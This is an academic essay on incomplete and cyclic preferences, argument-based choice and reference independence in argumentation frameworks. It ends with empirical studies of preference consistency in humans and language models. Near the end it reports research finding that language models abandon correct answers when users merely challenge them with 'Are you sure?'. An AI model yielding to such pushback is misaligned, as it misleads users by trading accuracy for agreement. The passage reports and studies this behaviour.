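Her ordering has a gap when law's income score is between 60 and 110. At 110, law is at least as good as the clarinet on every acceptable weighting, and at 60 the clarinet is at least as good as law on every acceptable weighting. A narrower range of acceptable weights would narrow this band of scores. If she accepted only the 50% weighting, the band would shrink to a single score of 80, at which the careers tie.

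Extensions and orderings of values can play the same role as weightings. If each one gives a complete ranking, the agent can keep the comparisons that all the rankings share. The Pareto rule does this with two scores.

Requiring all the functions to agree guarantees transitivity, because each function's ranking is transitive. An agent could instead count A as at least as good as B if at least one function ranks it that way. This makes its preferences complete but not transitive, because the clarinet then ties with both legal careers even though one of them is better than the other. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the same trade-off for agents that are unsure about probabilities.

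The mathematics is compatible with all four explanations. If the problem is ignorance, one function in the set is correct and the woman doesn't know which. If it is vagueness, each function is one way of making "better" precise, and a comparison is definitely true when all the functions agree on it. If the careers are incommensurable, no function is correct on its own.

A simpler model gives each option a range of values, but Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that this model is incompatible with parity. Ranges also lose information. Law ranges from 50 to 60 and better-paid law from 52 to 63. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them that the better-paid career scores higher on every weighting.

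### Choosing despite a gap

If an agent's ranking is incomplete at the top, the agent may have no option that is at least as good as all the others, but it can still choose one. Buridan's ass failed to choose between two equally good piles of hay and starved. Broome blames its death on a failure of rationality.

The rule Sen calls maximization permits any option that no other option beats. A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one acceptable weighting. In the choice between law and the clarinet, both rules permit either career.

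Now suppose the woman could also teach music, which she scores at 53 for both income and fulfilment. Its total is 53 on every weighting:

| Career | Total at 40% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% | Does any career beat it? | Is it ever best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50 | 55 | 60 | no | yes |
| Clarinet | 62 | 55 | 48 | no | yes |
| Teaching | 53 | 53 | 53 | no | no |

Law has a lower total than teaching at 40%, and the clarinet has a lower total than teaching at 60%, so neither beats teaching and Sen's rule permits it. The stricter rule excludes teaching because the better of the other two careers always has a total of at least 55.

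Which rule is better depends partly on why the gap exists. If the woman thinks that one weighting is correct but doesn't know which, teaching is a reasonable hedge, because it is never more than 9 points behind the best career, while law and the clarinet can each be 12 points behind. If "better" is vague, it counts against teaching that some career is definitely better, even though no particular career is definitely the better one. If the careers are incommensurable, as Raz thinks, no career is best, so teaching is no worse than the others in this respect.

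The rules agree here if she is willing to toss a coin between law and the clarinet. The toss has an expected total of 56, 55 or 54, depending on the weighting, so it beats teaching on every weighting. Sen's rule then excludes teaching too.

Both rules violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, much as Luc's choices did when the campsite was added to his options. If the better-paid legal career becomes available, the woman may still choose the clarinet but may no longer choose the original legal career. This seems reasonable for a single choice, but it leaves open whether such gaps in the ordering permit a sure loss over several choices.

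Chang objects to Sen's rule for a different reason, arguing that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, such as better, equal or on a par. If two careers are incomparable, the fact that neither is worse doesn't justify choosing either. Raz replies that the reasons for each career are enough to justify choosing it. An agent that chooses by arguments can cite those reasons, even if it can't explain why it rejected the other career.

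Gambles raise a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Caspar Hare. Suppose a fair coin will decide the woman's career, and she has to choose between two plans:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | law with a small bonus | clarinet with a small bonus |
| Plan Y | clarinet | law |

Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the outcomes of the two plans. But each plan gives her an even chance of either career, and only plan X adds a bonus. Every utility function in her set gives plan X the higher expected utility, so she prefers it according to the theory of Dubra and colleagues, and Hare agrees that she should choose it. If she collected arguments about heads and tails separately, however, they would not settle either case, and she could miss the bonus.

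## New arguments that reverse an earlier choice

Agents often hear new arguments after making a choice. As the ring of three showed, even a new argument that the agent doesn't accept can overturn the choice. Kampik and Nieves proved that most standard semantics allow such reversals, and traced them to loops of attacks.

### Reference independence

Suppose someone offered tea, a cookie or both takes only tea. If coffee is then added to the menu and they don't choose it, they should still take only tea. Taking tea and a cookie would violate reference independence, the requirement that adding items an agent does not choose leaves its earlier choice unchanged.

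Kampik and Nieves apply this to arguments by treating an agent as choosing which set of arguments to accept from all the sets it could accept. They consider only normal expansions of a framework, which can add new arguments and attacks to or from them, but remove nothing and add no attacks between existing arguments.

Because a framework can have several extensions, there are two versions of the condition. Let G′ be a normal expansion of G.

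- Strong reference independence: for every extension E of G and every extension E′ of G′, either E′ contains a new argument or E′ = E.
- Weak reference independence: for every extension E of G, there is at least one extension E′ of G′ that contains a new argument or equals E.

The strong version is too strict for any semantics that gives an agent a choice. In the Nixon diamond, the agent can accept {a} or {b}. A framework counts as a normal expansion of itself, so the strong version would require {a} and {b} to be the same set. Kampik and Nieves therefore focus on the weak version.

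### A product launch

In their main example, a consultant advises a company on whether to launch a product. At first she has one argument for the launch, p, and none against it, so she accepts p. She then consults the managers and adds three arguments, a, b and c. Argument a attacks both p and b, b attacks c, and c attacks a.

Suppose an engineer reports that the battery overheats and that the tester is unreliable. The tester calls the auditor unreliable, and the auditor calls the engineer unreliable. Under preferred semantics the consultant can accept none of the three arguments, because their attacks form a ring. She can't accept p either, because she accepts no argument against the engineer's report. Her only extension is now the empty set, which contains no new argument but differs from {p}, so three arguments that she doesn't accept have overturned her recommendation.

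Stage semantics gives a different result. A stage extension is a conflict-free set such that no other conflict-free set contains or attacks all the same arguments and more. The consultant can therefore accept {p, b}, {p, c} or {a}. Each contains a new argument, so reference independence holds. This is true even if she chooses {a} and advises against the launch, because she then accepts the engineer's report.

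### Which semantics pass

| Semantics | Weakly reference independent? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, preferred, stable, complete, semi-stable, ideal, eager | no | a attacks b; a new argument c completes a ring of three |
| Stage, stage2 | no | a and b attack each other; a new argument c attacks itself |
| Naive, CF2 | yes | none |

In the counterexample for stage semantics, the agent can at first accept either a or b. Then a new argument c is added, which attacks b and itself, and b attacks c in return. The set {b} and the arguments it attacks now cover all three arguments, while {a} covers only a and b. An agent that had accepted a must therefore switch to b, solely because b attacks c and a does not, even though no agent could accept c, since it attacks itself.

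Naive semantics accepts any conflict-free set that is not part of a larger one. It passes because either the new argument can be added to an old extension without conflict, or the old extension is still maximal without it. However, naive semantics ignores the direction of attacks. The tenant may still accept the argument from low rent even if the friend's point about heating attacks it and nobody answers that point.

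CF2 avoids this extreme. It divides the framework into groups in which every argument can reach every other by following attacks. The agent starts with the groups that no outside argument attacks. In each group it chooses a largest possible conflict-free set, then removes the arguments in later groups that the chosen ones attack before moving on to those groups. In the launch example, the ring is one group and p is another, which gives the same three extensions as stage semantics.

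Passing the weak test guarantees only that the agent has a consistent option, which it may not take. In a ring of three arguments, CF2 allows {a}, {b} or {c}. An agent that accepted a before c arrived violates the condition if it now picks {b}. A cautious agent, which accepts only the arguments shared by all the extensions, also violates the condition because it now accepts nothing.

### How this differs from monotony

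Logicians have related conditions for reasoning with growing information:

- Monotony: the agent never gives up an argument it has accepted.
- Cautious monotony: the agent keeps the arguments it has accepted if no new argument attacks them.

Monotony is too strict a requirement for an agent that can discover it was wrong. If a new argument b attacks a and nothing attacks b, the agent should give up a. Reference independence allows the agent to do so because it accepts b. Kampik and Nieves proved that monotony implies reference independence for semantics whose extensions are maximal conflict-free or maximal admissible sets, but that the converse doesn't hold.

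Cautious monotony and reference independence don't imply each other. In the launch example, cautious monotony lets the consultant drop p because the engineer's report attacks it, but reference independence doesn't. The opposite can happen when an agent has accepted a under stage semantics in a ring where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. A new argument d, which nothing attacks, then attacks b. Since d defeats b, nothing stops c from defeating a, and the agent ends up with {c, d}. This seems reasonable, and reference independence allows it because the agent accepts d. Cautious monotony forbids it because d doesn't attack a.

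Rational monotony is stricter than cautious monotony. It lets an agent drop arguments it has accepted only if a new argument that the agent could accept attacks them. Rational monotony does imply reference independence, but of the semantics Kampik and Nieves examined, only naive semantics satisfies rational monotony.

### Loops and safe expansions

All these reversals depend on loops of attacks. Suppose that after an expansion, an agent accepts a set that contains only old arguments and attacks every argument outside it. The set then attacks every other old argument, so it is also a stable extension of the original framework. Dung proved that a finite framework without loops has exactly one extension, which is stable. If neither framework has a loop, the agent must therefore accept the same set as before.

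Kampik and Nieves found a somewhat more general class of safe expansions, in which the original framework may contain loops. A normal expansion is safe if it adds no loops and no path of attacks leads from a loop to a new argument. They proved that such expansions preserve weak reference independence under nine semantics, including grounded and preferred.

The weaker restriction of banning only loops with an odd number of arguments is not enough. If a attacks b, two new arguments c and d can complete a loop of four, after which grounded semantics accepts nothing. Keeping old arguments out of new loops is not enough either, because the ring in the launch example consists entirely of new arguments. Removing arguments can also change what an agent accepts. For example, removing c from a ring of three makes an agent that accepted nothing accept a.

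Kampik and Nieves concede that avoiding loops is often impractical. It is especially hard in decisions, because arguments for rival options attack each other whenever neither is stronger. They suggest using loops as a warning instead. If an adviser proposes additions that create a loop, the client can check whether those additions have changed any earlier conclusions.

### Adding preferences between arguments

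Amgoud and Cayrol introduced preference-based argumentation, which ranks arguments by strength. Kampik and Nieves examined a version in which an agent accepts an argument if it is at least as strong as every argument that attacks it. They found that new arguments can then reverse an earlier choice even when the attacks do not form a loop.

Suppose the agent accepts arguments a and c, which nothing attacks. A new argument d attacks a, and c attacks d. The agent ranks c above d but can't compare a with d. It rejects d because c is stronger, but it also rejects a, because a is not at least as strong as d.

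This counterexample depends on the acceptance rule, which ignores whether an attacker itself survives. Under Dung's semantics, c defeats d, which defends a, so the agent keeps a. A ring of three is a more serious problem because, if the agent can't compare its members, the ranking removes none of the attacks and Dung's semantics still accept nothing.

A complete and transitive ranking of all the arguments solves the problem under Dung's semantics, if an attack succeeds only when the attacker is stronger than its target. Successful attacks then run only from stronger to weaker arguments, so they can't form a loop. But the agent then needs complete and transitive preferences over its arguments before it can have reliable preferences over its options. Even a complete ranking of values is not enough in Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, because attacks between arguments with the same value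 still succeed and can form a loop.

### When a new argument changes an option's status

Amgoud and Vesic (2010), in *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems*, worked out which new arguments can change the four statuses in their scheme: acceptable, negotiable, non-supported and rejected. They consider one new practical argument, e, in favour of an option that the agent already has. Under both grounded and preferred semantics:

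- Arguments about facts keep their status, because practical arguments can't attack them.
- If an argument about facts that belongs to every extension defeats e, all the old arguments keep their status.
- Otherwise, e can improve the status of other arguments for its own option and worsen the status of arguments for rival options, but never the reverse.

Under grounded semantics, they also show that e turns an acceptable option into a rejected one exactly when three conditions hold. The option must be a rival of the one that e supports, and no accepted argument about facts may defeat e. The third condition is that e defeats every argument for the rival option whose attackers, if any, are all defeated by accepted arguments about facts. E can have this effect even if the agent doesn't accept it.

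The two flats can illustrate the structure of one of their examples. The tenant has two arguments for the hill flat, its short walk and its garden. The only argument for the river flat is its low rent, which the missing heating defeats. The hill flat is therefore acceptable and the river flat is rejected. The tenant then learns that the river flat has a fine view, but can't compare the view with the walk or the garden. The argument from the view attacks the arguments from the walk and the garden, and they both attack it. Under grounded semantics the tenant accepts none of the three, so both flats are rejected and tie.

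Adding a third flat that has no arguments for it turns the tie into a reversal. The hill flat ranks above the third flat until the tenant hears about the view. Then the third flat ranks first, because a non-supported option ranks above a rejected one. The tenant doesn't accept the argument for the river flat, but hearing it has reversed the order of the other two.

Under this scheme, an option can also rank lower because someone gave a weak argument for it. If someone praises the third flat's doorbell and a stronger argument defeats that argument, the flat drops from non-supported to rejected, which is a lower rank.

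Amgoud and Vesic also studied a variant for negotiation, in which there are no arguments about facts and all practical arguments conflict, even those for the same option. Under preferred semantics, an argument is rejected exactly when another is strictly stronger. If a new argument is rejected, no old argument's status changes, because whatever is stronger than the new argument already outranks everything the new argument could defeat. If the agent can't compare a new argument with the strongest arguments, the new argument is not rejected, and it turns an acceptable option into a negotiable one.

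### Is accepting nothing a preference?

Kampik and Nieves interpret the consultant's empty extension as a preference for accepting nothing over accepting p. But she might have suspended judgment instead. Many argumentation theorists distinguish arguments defeated by an accepted argument from undecided ones, and p is undecided. On this reading she has gone from "yes" to "don't know", which is not a reversal of preference. Kampik and Nieves set this distinction aside to match the economic model, in which every choice reveals a preference. They add that whether an agent should satisfy reference independence may depend on the application.

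The company must either launch the product or not, so it can't just suspend judgment, as people naturally do when evidence about a fact conflicts. Kampik (2020) lists undecided arguments as an open problem for this reason. The arguments don't settle what the company should do while its consultant is undecided, so it needs a default. The managers' quarrel is enough to stop the launch if the default is not to launch, but it changes nothing if the default is to keep to the last recommendation.

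The consultant may also be right to change her advice. If an overheating battery could start a fire, she can reasonably refuse to recommend the launch even if she isn't convinced that the engineer is reliable. She hasn't refuted the warning just because she doesn't accept it, and this difference matters most when a mistake would do serious harm. Kampik and Gabbay, in *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, similarly accept that the right response to conflicting evidence depends on the case. A court may dismiss two contradictory witness statements in one case and choose between them in another, on grounds such as the context.

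The comparison with menus is also imperfect, because coffee is an alternative to tea, whereas the engineer's report is evidence about the product. Normal expansions leave the attacks between old arguments unchanged, but they can add information about what those arguments claim. Reference independence is therefore more plausible when each argument stands for an option and an attack means that one option beats another, as with the accountant's job offers.

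In another respect, the condition is too weak, because it requires nothing once the agent accepts a new argument, even an irrelevant one. Suppose the managers also mention that the packaging is ready, and nobody disputes this. The consultant's only preferred extension now contains just the argument about packaging. She has still dropped p because of the same unresolved disagreement, but she no longer violates reference independence.

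Kampik and Gabbay give a real example of a new belief that makes a change of mind formally consistent. The football manager José Mourinho had said he would never join Tottenham because he loved the fans of its rival Chelsea too much. When a journalist asked him in 2019 what had changed, he replied that he had said it before Chelsea sacked him.

### Three repairs and what they cost

Kampik, Nieves and Gabbay (2022), in *Ensuring reference independence and cautious monotony in abstract argumentation*, propose three ways to keep successive conclusions consistent. As their names suggest, the reductionist approach cuts the framework down and the expansionist approach adds to it. These two apply generally but may require extensive changes to the framework.

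The launch example shows why such changes are a serious drawback. If the consultant removes the engineer's report, she can recommend the launch. If she removes the auditor's criticism of the engineer instead, she has to accept the report and advise against the launch. Both changes satisfy reference independence. Additions have the same problem, since she could recommend the launch after adding a new objection to the engineer but would have to advise against it after adding one to the auditor. Consistency alone doesn't determine which change she should make, and after either one her framework no longer matches what the managers told her.

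The extension-selecting approach does not change the framework. Whenever new arguments arrive, the agent selects an extension that fits its earlier conclusion. This is always possible if the semantics is weakly reference independent and meets some further simple conditions, but grounded, preferred and stable semantics do not meet these conditions. With CF2, the consultant can keep recommending the launch by selecting {p, b} or {p, c}. She then has to side with the tester or the auditor, though she has no more reason to trust either of them than to trust the engineer.

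An agent's conclusions may also depend on the order in which it hears the arguments. In a ring of three arguments, an agent that first hears *a* and *b* accepts *a* and can keep it when *c* arrives. Another agent that first hears *b* and *c* accepts *b* and can keep it when *a* arrives, so the two can end up with different conclusions from the same arguments.

Kampik and Gabbay (2021) point out in *The Degrees of Monotony-Dilemma in Abstract Argumentation* that an agent that stays close to its last conclusion may still move away from earlier ones. Suppose an agent using preferred semantics accepts a and b. A new argument c then attacks b, so the agent accepts a and c. Next, d attacks a, while e and c attack each other. The agent can now accept {c, d} or {b, d, e}. It selects {c, d}, which shares one argument with its last conclusion, while {b, d, e} shares none. The agent has now lost both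 of its original arguments, although it could have kept b by selecting {b, d, e}.

### Deliberated judgment

An agent can look for positions that no further argument would overturn, instead of making each conclusion fit the previous one. Cailloux and Meinard (2019) develop this idea in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, for analysts who help clients make decisions. The client's reactions determine which arguments succeed. One argument trumps another if the client thinks it makes the other ineffective. Clients can change their minds about this because of their mood or something they have heard, so the theory covers every perspective that a client might take.

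- An argument is decisive if no argument trumps it from any perspective.
- A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is untenable if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument from every perspective.

The client's deliberated judgment consists of all the justifiable propositions, which may include rankings such as "A should rank above B". For example, a client expects rain because the forecast predicts it, but then recalls that forecasts are often wrong. He would accept the reply that they are more often right than wrong. An argument that adds both the objection and the reply to the original can be decisive, even though the original was not. If it is, "It will rain" belongs to his deliberated judgment, even if he currently denies it because he hasn't thought of the reply.

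An analyst can't observe every perspective a client might take. The analyst can only ask whether, at the moment, the client thinks one argument trumps another. Cailloux and Meinard's first theorem gives four conditions under which such questions are enough:

- Answerability: if the client thinks from some perspectives but not others that one argument trumps another, then some further argument trumps the first.
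- Closure under reinstatement: if an objection trumps an argument but a decisive reply always trumps the objection, there is another argument that does the same work as the original and avoids the objection, without being open to new ones.
- Bounded width: no argument has infinitely many arguments that trump it.
- Bounded length: there is no endless chain of arguments in which each trumps the next, which also rules out loops.

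If these conditions hold, every proposition is either justifiable or untenable. The analyst can also build a model of the client's reasoning and test it by asking the client questions. The model passes if the client agrees that the model's arguments support its conclusions, that the model has an effective reply to every objection, and that it has an effective objection to every argument for a proposition it leaves out. The theorem guarantees that some model passes, and that any model that passes gives exactly the client's deliberated judgment.

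Cailloux and Meinard illustrate the test with a politician who is deciding whether to propose spending more on biodiversity than on foreign relations. A large survey suggests voters would approve. One objection is that the survey's measure is very rough, and another is that biodiversity is too abstract to value. The analyst replies that people's preferences about biodiversity are themselves rough, and that abstract ideas matter to many people when they decide. If the politician accepts both replies and has no other objections, the proposal belongs to her deliberated judgment.

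Closure under reinstatement distinguishes refuted objections from unresolved ones, which reference independence does not. A new objection can't remove a proposition from the deliberated judgment if a decisive argument always trumps the objection, because the client can build the reply into the original argument. An objection that the client can neither accept nor answer can still prevent an argument from being decisive. If the consultant's ring of three contains all the relevant arguments, the launch is neither justifiable nor untenable, regardless of the order in which she heard them.

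Cailloux and Meinard call their four conditions heroic, because every rewording of an objection counts as a new argument and a client may say that some unclear arguments trump one another in a circle. Their second theorem therefore applies similar conditions only to a set of clear arguments. This set must cover the topic, so that the client can answer or replace any argument outside it. If a discovery adds new arguments but the old set still covers the topic, the analyst's conclusions remain valid without a new test.

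When even these weaker conditions fail, the test may not work. The analyst can still look for decisive arguments directly or use another method. A client can also promise to meet the conditions, for instance by not letting mood affect her answers, but the process fails if she later withdraws the promise. Cailloux and Meinard leave the question of how often real clients meet the conditions to later studies.

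They defend the ban on loops by comparing trumping to strict preference, which decision theorists commonly assume to be free of cycles. The comparison doesn't help with an agent like the accountant, whose strict preferences do form a cycle. Stability wouldn't remove her cycle either, because a deliberated judgment can contain conflicting propositions. For example, a client who trusts two forecasters equally may find both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" justifiable.

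Each step of the accountant's cycle rests on the same kind of argument, that one offer is better than another on two of three equally important criteria. Cailloux and Meinard suggest one could reply that it makes no sense to treat all criteria equally, but the accountant thinks that hers do matter equally. If nothing else would change her mind, all three arguments are decisive and her deliberated judgment is a cycle. That judgment would change only if she came to see the cycle itself as an objection to counting criteria.

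## How consistent people and language models are when they choose by reasons

The accountant is an invented example, and her job offers have exactly the pattern that makes choosing by a majority of reasons produce a cycle. Psychologists and economists have looked for such cycles in real choices since the 1950s, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. The results are hard to interpret because someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have cyclic preferences, or may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change their mind between questions.

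### Marriage partners and gambles

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory cannot describe many people's preferences even approximately, because people who use several criteria will sometimes choose in cycles. In his best-known experiment, 62 students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beats one of the others on two of the three criteria, as with the accountant's offers. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction expected if students choose the partner who is better on most criteria.

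Random error could explain why the cycles ran in one direction, even though it might be expected to produce cycles in both. Of the 62 students, 57 preferred the second partner to the third, and the opposite cycle requires the reverse preference, so a single slip was much more likely to produce the predicted cycle. Since each student made each choice only once, we can't tell from the experiment whether the cycles came from slips or from cyclic preferences.

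Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had people repeat their choices many times. He used five gambles, each with a single prize and otherwise no payment:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when two gambles were neighbours and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Gustafsson's academic followed the same kind of rule, ignoring small differences in salary but not large ones.

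Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, all in the predicted direction, and five of these results were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One participant said afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart. He didn't think this could lead to a cycle, but he wasn't sure.

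The screening was fair, since Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles at all, but it means that the six-out-of-eight result doesn't measure how common cycles are. Cycles also depend on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern in a short test with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the odds.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and tailored the applicants to the gap in ability that each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the trios of applicants were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses and the 30% predicted by the threshold rule.

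### Changing preferences or cyclic ones

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a professor whose student always offers her two places to meet. She picks whichever is nearer, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time, which is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

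Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a model in which a person has a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking can change. If someone prefers A to B with probability p and B to C with probability q, both preferences must hold at once with probability at least p + q − 1, and whenever they do, the person also prefers A to C. Tversky's participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. The model then requires a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20, but the participant chose it only three times.

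A shortfall of that size can easily arise by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of participant 1's choices together and found no significant violation of the model. Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated it significantly. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that earlier researchers had pooled across participants. Four violated the model significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance at the 5% level.

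They then repeated the gambles experiment at 2007 prices with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Each student again made each choice 20 times. Only one student violated the model, and did so on both sets of cash gambles but not on the other prizes. In simulations, the test detected most violations, rejecting the model for about 77% of 1,000 alternatives drawn at random from outside it.

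This is good evidence that strong, stable cycles are rare, but it does not show that these people had transitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses against these preferences a third of the time. That person's choices would have exactly the professor's proportions and would pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also fit the data, though they prefer the simpler model. It still seems wrong to me to rule out a cyclic preference for the participant in Tversky's study who described his own rule and followed it closely.

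 His explanation is evidence that the choice proportions alone cannot supply.

Researchers still disagree, partly because they use different standards. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals' majority choices formed the predicted cycles. The professor would also count as cyclic by that standard. *Risky decision making* lists several failures to reproduce Tversky's pattern, and notes that he had not allowed for a mixture of transitive preferences, with or without errors. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the method of Regenwetter and colleagues, which treats each choice as a fresh draw from a mixture of preferences, with another way to analyse the same kind of data.

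When people choose between romantic partners, their preferences seem to form fewer cycles than May's experiment suggested. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He (2021) had participants choose repeatedly between potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. Few showed cycles, and transitive models best described most participants' choices.

Cycles may be easier to produce when the same persuasive reason favours the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. The probability is 5/9 that the first pays more than the second, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. "This one will probably pay more" is a reason to prefer each lottery to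 the next in the cycle, although all three have the same average prize. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and argue that people's choices between them show cycles even after allowing for random variation in transitive preferences.

Most of these experiments can't detect incomplete preferences. Tversky's participants had to pick one gamble, so anyone who found two of them incomparable would still have picked one, perhaps a different one each time. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that choices close to fifty-fifty are especially likely to form majority cycles by chance. An incomplete preference can therefore be mistaken for random error or even for a cycle.

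### When people have to give reasons

Asking people to justify their choices seems to increase one kind of inconsistency, though we might expect it to make people more consistent if cycles came from carelessness. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson found that a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look good, had a stronger effect on people who expected to justify their choices to others.

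A decoy gives people an easy argument for one option, which is that it is plainly better than the decoy. The argument is true but irrelevant to how that option compares with its real rival. Random error wouldn't consistently favour the option that beats the decoy, so the result suggests that preferences depend on the menu of options.

In a field study of baked beans, Doyle and colleagues (1999) found a decoy effect in real purchases. The ordinary can's share of sales rose once the small can was on the shelf. Changing preferences like the professor's can't explain this. If every shopper has a ranking that doesn't depend on what is on the shelf, adding a can may lower the other cans' shares but can't raise them. So either the selection on the shelf affected shoppers' rankings, or something else differed between the two periods. A shopper might reply that the small can showed that the ordinary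 one was good value, but it showed this only by comparison with a can that almost nobody bought.

*Reason-Based Choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) argues that people often choose by looking for reasons, and that different questions bring different reasons to mind. One of its examples is a custody dispute between two parents. One parent is average in every respect. The other has a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% of people chose the second parent. When another group was asked who should be denied it, 55% chose the second parent. If the questions were equivalent, the two shares would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. The paper's explanation is that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject, and the second parent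 has more of both.

Many Labs 2, a large 2018 project that repeated 28 psychological studies, did not replicate this result. It found a small effect in the opposite direction, with shares that added up to less than 100%. The custody case is therefore poor evidence for a general rule about choosing and rejecting, but it still clearly illustrates how such an inconsistency could arise.

### Language models choosing between options

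Language models are in some ways easier to test than students. Researchers can ask each question in a new conversation, so the model has no memory of its earlier answers, and for some models they can read the probability of each answer directly.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger models had fewer cycles and firmer preferences than smaller ones across a wide range of outcomes. They treat this firmness as a form of completeness. Firmness differs from completeness in the sense used so far, because a model that must name one of two outcomes will name one even if no ranking follows from its reasons.

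Language models now rarely show preference cycles on simple trade-offs. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and their risk. On an index where 1 means no cycles, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B all scored 1.000, and the lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk. When options differ on only two numbers, a model that trades one off against the other at a stable rate will rank them transitively.

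Moral choices are a harder test of consistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two one-sentence situations was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each situation breached one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. There were six sets of situations, graded by severity, and each model saw every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

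In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. That is far more than expected by chance, since only about one in 400 possible patterns of wins among seven options has no cycles. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a ranking. But only eight sets, six of them GPT-5.2's, still fitted one when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%.

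### The order of the options, decoys and pushback

Wasson and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the situations in the prompt changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Any difference counted, even two neighbouring principles changing places, but some were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven breaches in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

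The effect of sentence order isn't random error in the usual sense, because the researchers read the probabilities directly and the same prompt always gave the same ones. It isn't a justified response to context either, because the order of two sentences doesn't affect which one describes the greater wrong. People's moral judgments also shift with order, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effect is larger in models.

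Averaging makes these models look more consistent than they are. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all severities and both orders, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Pooling the professor's choices had the opposite effect.

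The same caution applies to the portfolios, because Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before they tested for cycles. When they offered two identical portfolios, most models strongly favored one position. That tendency can decide a choice between two portfolios that are almost equally good.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than another on the menu. On an index where 1 means that the addition left the odds between the original two portfolios unchanged, models scored from 0.12 (Gemma 4 31B) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). This menu-dependence is milder than the bean buyers', because the addition mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio. It rarely changed which one the model preferred, and would do so only when the model was nearly indifferent.

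Models can also give up an answer when a user merely questions it. In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions with known answers, then challenged their responses with replies such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average and became less accurate. Such replies contain no argument about the question, so a change of answer is hard to justify, and random changes would not explain why the challenges had such a regular effect. These models are now old, and the questions concerned facts and classifications, so the figures may not apply to current models or to preferences.

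### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer much the same explanation for models as Regenwetter and colleagues do for people. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The tasks were to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

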